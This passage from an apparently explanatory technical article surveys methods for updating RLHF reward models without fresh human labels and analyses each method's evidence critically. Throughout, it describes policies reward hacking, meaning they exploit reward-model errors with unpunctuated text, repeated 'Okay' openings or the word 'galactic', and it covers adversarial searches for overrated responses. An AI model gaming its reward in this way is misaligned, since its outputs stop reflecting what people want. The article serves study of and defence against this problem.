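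Useful response pairs become harder to find as the policy improves. In Meta's data, the share of pairs that annotators could barely separate grew over time. Its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of helpfulness pairs with a clear winner, but on only 54.7% of near-ties. If annotators would prefer one response 75% of the time, about 15 independent labels are typically enough to establish that it is better, but if they would prefer it 52% of the time, it takes about 2,400. Each round can therefore need more labels than the last to provide an equally reliable training signal.

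### Cost and delay

In 2017, human labels cost about as much as computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of training on one Atari game cost about $25, and that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 for five hours of labor at the US minimum wage. People needed a few seconds to compare two short clips.

Reading takes much longer. In Meta's data for Llama 2, the average response had 234 tokens and came after several turns of conversation. If each comparison took two minutes (a guess), 1.4 million of them would require about 47,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work for one person. Developers save some of this effort by getting several judgements from the same reading. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to choose the best of four responses, and in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators compared responses at every turn of a dialogue.

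Labelling also delays each round. Meta's PPO runs on its 70-billion-parameter model took 18 to 37 hours (200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each), while new comparisons arrived once a week, so annotation rather than computing time probably determined the length of each round. A policy can overoptimise within a day, but a corrected reward model takes several more days to arrive, so developers still need a KL penalty or early stopping to limit the damage in the meantime.

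Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, describe fresh human comparisons as usually infeasible for open-source developers with limited resources. Their recipe still collects new responses in repeated rounds, but a model trained on public preference data labels them in place of human annotators.

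## Updating the reward model without new human comparisons

When a model labels responses in place of people, its labels can reflect only what it has already learned. Retraining the current reward model on its own labels for the policy's latest responses would therefore correct nothing. In the length example, the straight-line reward model would score a 600-word answer above a 400-word one, and a new line fitted to that label would still slope upwards. Improving a reward model without new human judgements requires information from another source, such as an answer checker or another model, or at least better use of the old comparisons.

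### Reweighting the old comparisons

The best fit for a reward model changes as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore refits the reward model to the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is likelier to write. If p is the starting policy and q the current one, the weight of a pair of responses A and B is

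w = (q(A)/p(A)) × (q(B)/p(B))

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write A and half as likely to write B, the pair's loss is multiplied by w = 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The starting policy produced the pair with probability p(A) × p(B), and multiplying this by w gives q(A) × q(B), the probability that the current policy would produce it. The weighted loss on old pairs therefore equals, on average, the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy.

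In the length example, the old comparisons cover answers of 100 to 200 words. When the policy writes about 190 words, weighting these comparisons lowers the fitted slope from 1.25 to about 1.05, which is right for that length. At 400 words the slope should be zero, but the old comparisons include no answers near that length, so the weighted fit depends on the answers closest to 200 words, where the slope is still 1.

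Weighting also helps only if the reward model is too simple to fit human preferences exactly. Otherwise it would only add noise.

With long responses, the weights become so noisy that a few pairs would dominate the fit. Suppose both responses in a pair have 106 tokens, the longest that Ackermann and colleagues allowed in their instruction experiments. If the current policy makes every token 10% more likely than the starting policy did, the pair's weight is 1.1^212, or about 600 million. If it makes every token 10% less likely, the weight is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

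A standard way to estimate how many equally weighted comparisons would be as informative is to divide the number of comparisons by their average squared weight. For a policy that matches best-of-16, the average squared weight of a pair is about 68, so the 278,496 comparisons in these experiments would be as informative as about 4,100 equally weighted ones. For best-of-1,000, they would be as informative as about one.

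### What flattening leaves of the correction

To make the weights less extreme, Ackermann and colleagues raise them to a power η between 0 and 1. Setting η = 1 applies the full correction, and η = 0 counts every comparison equally. Their main language experiments used η = 0.001. They also replaced each weight w with w/(0.9 + 0.1 × w) before applying the power, which caps it at 10.

| Original weight | η = 0.03, no cap | η = 0.001, no cap | η = 0.001 with cap |
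|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 1.83 | 1.020 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 1.005 | 1.002 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.51 | 0.978 | 0.978 |

With the settings in the last column, the most favoured comparison counts only about 2.5% more than the least favoured one, so almost none of the correction remains. Ackermann and colleagues describe η = 0.001 as roughly taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, but this setting corrects considerably less than the geometric mean would. For two responses of 106 tokens each, the geometric mean corresponds to an exponent of 1/212, or 0.0047, and would give weights of 1.1 and 0.9 in the example above.

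### Where the gains came from

The results were nevertheless good. The researchers trained each policy for three rounds of 100,000 samples, refitting the reward model between rounds. The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference responses, as judged by a gold model. The comparison runs used PPO, or GRPO for the largest policy, with a fixed reward model.

| Policy and task | Fixed reward model | Three rounds |
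|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, instructions | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instructions | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points, and the other rows come from single runs. When GPT-4.1 nano labelled the training pairs and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. A complete run with the 1-billion-parameter policy took 653 minutes with refitting, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

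However, the method also changes the KL penalty. At the start of each round, the current policy becomes the new reference, as in a reference reset. An ablation with Pythia 1B on summaries, using one seed, separates this change from the rest:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a reset value network | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moving reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
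| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for about 8 of the 12 points gained. The other 4 may come from retraining itself rather than from the weights, because the full method trains a new reward model each round, and a new training run can change the random errors that the policy was exploiting. The researchers did not test retraining the reward model on the same comparisons with equal weights, which was needed to isolate the effect of the weights.

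Other results suggest that the weights matter little. In two-round runs without the cap, strengthening the correction thirtyfold brought no clear benefit. The win rate was 74.3% at η = 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, against 64.4% for PPO. The theory also calls for refitting after every policy update, but refitting more often gave worse policies. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because the value network was inaccurate after each reset.

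The two-dimensional example discussed earlier used the full weights and supports the theory better than the language-model experiments do. Those experiments show that the combined procedure works, but they provide little evidence for importance weighting itself.

### Adapting to unlabelled responses

Importance weighting needs no new responses, whereas DIAL, introduced in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), uses unlabelled responses from the current policy. DIAL adds a second output, called a critic, to the reward model. The critic learns to distinguish the features of the old, labelled responses from those of the new ones. Training then adjusts the network to make the two sets of features hard to tell apart, while the reward output continues to fit the old comparisons.

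The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Wu and Choudhury prove that

error on new responses ≤ error on old responses + (K/2) × Wasserstein distance

where K limits how quickly the reward model's score can change between similar responses. The distance in this bound is between the responses themselves, which no change to the reward model can reduce. DIAL reduces the distance between features instead, and that does not ensure that it matches good new responses with good old ones.

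In the length example, the network could match answers of 500 to 600 words with answers of 100 to 200 words, shortest with shortest and longest with longest. The critic would then detect no difference between the two groups, but the reward model would score 600-word answers above 500-word ones, even though quality falls over that range. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the network can learn such shortcuts. A perfect match would also give old and new responses the same distribution of scores, even if training had made the new responses much better or worse.

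DIAL worked well when the same preferences applied in a different form. It raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% for reward models trained on English comparisons and tested in Korean, Thai and Chinese. It helped less when the model learned from short fragments of student essays and then scored whole essays, a shift closer to what happens when a policy's answers keep getting longer. There, the rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.51 to 0.56, about the same as with two simpler methods. Training on labelled essays gave 0.86.

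In a small reinforcement learning test, the researchers used PPO to train a 2-billion-parameter policy on 227 questions that were either harmful or only sounded harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. After each pass over the questions, they adapted the reward model to the policy's new responses. Across three seeds, this helped the policy learn sooner when to answer and when to refuse, and it did better on held-out questions. The test scored only the choice between complying and refusing, so the result is weak evidence about open-ended writing.

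### Labels from agreement among responses

Machine labels can also come from agreement among the policy's own responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) sample ten responses to each instruction and use a language model to group them by meaning. If the largest group is big enough, they take its highest-scoring response as the winner and a random response from another group as the loser. They add these pairs to the human comparisons, retrain the reward model, and train a new policy starting from the supervised model.

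The method assumes that the most common answer is usually right. This is reasonable for a question with one correct answer, where mistakes tend to differ. It is much less convincing for open-ended writing, and it may fail exactly when the policy has overoptimised. If eight of ten responses contain the same flattering but false claim, the method could label that claim as preferred. The current reward model's scores also determine the winner within the group, so its errors can pass into the new labels.

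With 7-billion-parameter models, people preferred the new policy's responses to those of an older OpenAI model in 57.4% of comparisons, against 55.1% for PPO. Simulated annotators preferred the new policy's responses in 50.2% of comparisons, against 46.8% for PPO. The test used 805 instructions, so each rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points and the gains could be partly due to chance.

A second version, which uses no machine labels, trains the reward model's features to keep what two responses to the same prompt have in common and discard the rest. It reached 56.5% with human judges. Because two responses to the same prompt can differ in quality, this training might also discard some of the information a reward model needs.

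Ackermann and colleagues found no public code for the machine-labelling method, so they wrote their own version, which usually did worse than ordinary PPO. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it averaged 57.1% across three seeds (standard deviation 9.7 points), compared with 62.9% for PPO. It also did worse in both tests with Qwen, and did slightly better only with Pythia 1B on instructions.

### Answer checkers and reference outputs

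A program that can check the answer is a more dependable source of labels. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that scores the policy's response given the question and a reference answer. After each policy update, *Cooper* updates the reward model on pairs built from the policy's latest responses.

The winner in each pair is a response that a rule-based checker accepts. In a test on 1,098 answers, 96% of those the checker accepted were correct, but it recognised only 63% of the correct answers because it often failed to parse unusual formats. Only 72% of the answers it rejected were wrong, so its rejections make poor labels. An assistant language model therefore creates the loser by rewriting the winning response to reach a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that it no longer accepts the result.

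When the reward model was frozen, accuracy on one test set fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the training reward jumped close to its maximum of 1. When the reward model was updated continuously, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy did not collapse. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training.

| Reward | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
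| No reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The paper reports 38.9% for the fixed reward model with Qwen, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%. With either figure, updating the reward model prevented a severe failure. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test stayed at about 89.7% throughout, so that test could not have distinguished a reward model that resists exploitation from one that does not.

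The gain over the checker alone was only half a point. The new information comes from the checker and the reference answers, so the method works only where developers already have a usable rule-based reward. The result shows that frequent correction can stop a policy from exploiting a learned reward, but the method offers no way to correct the reward on open-ended tasks.

Where no checker exists, developers can use fixed examples of good output. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this for a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator. Its reward model scores the generator's noisy internal representation of a video, which avoids the computation needed to produce finished frames but makes the reward very easy to exploit. Without any restraint, the videos began to blur after about 15 updates against a fixed reward model and had collapsed by step 100. With a loss that kept the generator close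 to real videos, the reward still rose over 1,000 steps, but the share of test videos with noticeable motion fell from 68% to 28%.

Updating the reward model was not enough to prevent this. In one such run, the share of moving videos rose to 90% by step 300 and then fell to 19% by step 750. One cause was a fixed target score of 0.9. The updated reward model gave both real and generated videos about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and every update kept pushing it toward higher scores.

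CORE trains the reward model to score a preferred real video above both a less-preferred real one and the generator's latest video for the same prompt. It trains the generator only to match the preferred video's score, so this part of the generator's loss is zero once the scores match. Another term keeps the features of generated videos close to those of the preferred ones. In 100-step runs from the same starting point, the share of moving videos ended at 57% with the fixed target, 69% with the matching target, and 82% to 85% with the feature term added.

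Su and colleagues report an average quality score of 84.1 for the full method, compared with 81.4 for the original generator, but their appendix lists two runs of the full method at the same step that average 81.0 and 81.4. The evidence that the method avoids collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence for better videos, but it covers only short runs.

The new labels are correct only if a preferred real video is always better than a generated one. For language models, the equivalent assumption can easily be false. In OpenAI's 2020 experiments, labellers mostly preferred the final policy's summaries to the original human-written ones, so labelling every original as the winner would usually have been wrong.

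### Searching for responses the reward model overrates

Instead of waiting for a policy to exploit the reward model, developers can look for its errors beforehand. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores low. When the first score, r₁, is above the average for ordinary responses to the prompt, this policy's reward is

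r₁ − λ × r₂

where r₂ is the second score and λ is usually above 1. With λ = 2, a response with scores of 1.5 and −2 earns 5.5, while one that both models score 1.5 earns −1.5. Responses that fall below the threshold for r₁ always earn less than those above it.

The researchers keep the responses with unusually strong disagreement and label each one as worse than an above-average response from the supervised model. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons and retrain the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their search no longer succeeds.

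The method found errors in reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, with success rates above 80%. Some of the overrated responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. With the retrained reward models, policies could train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

Disagreement between reward models tracks quality better on the adversarial policy's responses than on ordinary ones. In a gold-model test, its correlation with true quality was −0.70 on the adversarial policy's responses, compared with −0.05 on the supervised model's. This supports using disagreement to find extreme failures, even though it is a poor guide to small differences in quality.

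The new information comes from the second reward model. For the large public reward models, the second model came from a different training process, which could bring in different human judgements. In the gold-model experiments, the two models differed only in their random seeds. The search gets no reward for finding an error that both models share, so the reward model may still have errors when the search fails.

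### Penalties written during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method that leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its scores as problems appear. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses and their scores. It looks for undesirable habits that training is reinforcing and can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller language model checks every new response against the list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled responses trigger it.

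The researchers tested this with a 35-billion-parameter policy on counselling conversations and short stories. They measured quality with separate benchmarks for each task. The "end" scores are averages over steps 150 to 200.

| Task | Reward model alone, best | Reward model alone, end | Dynalize, best | Dynalize, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

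On both tasks, Dynalize scored higher at the end of training than the best checkpoint from ordinary training, so early stopping could not have produced the same gain. The language model that proposed the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. With a different judge, Kimi K3, the difference at the end of training was similar, 4.05 against 3.59.

Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies ended up starting with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Repetition also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The share of reasoning texts naming the Reddit forum that supplied the story prompts rose from 1% to 59%. Dynalize can penalize such habits only after they appear, and replies starting with "Okay" spread in the same way under it until a penalty explicitly covered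 them.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to fix the reward model itself using the results from Dynalize. They built about 15,000 pairs in which the losing response had at least one of the penalised habits and the winning one had none, and added them to about 30,000 original training examples. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as the old one on the test set (78.6% compared with 78.5%).

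Retraining did not prevent reward hacking. When the researchers trained a policy against the new reward model without penalties, the counselling score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. Most of the habits Dynalize found with the new reward model differed from the earlier ones.

The choice of winners may have contributed to this. Each winner had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new pairs could also have reinforced errors not yet on the list. The researchers also retrained the reward model only once and then froze it, whereas Hong and colleagues corrected theirs after every policy update. Still, the 15,000 pairs targeted the exact habits that had caused the first failure, and the policy developed other habits that caused problems.
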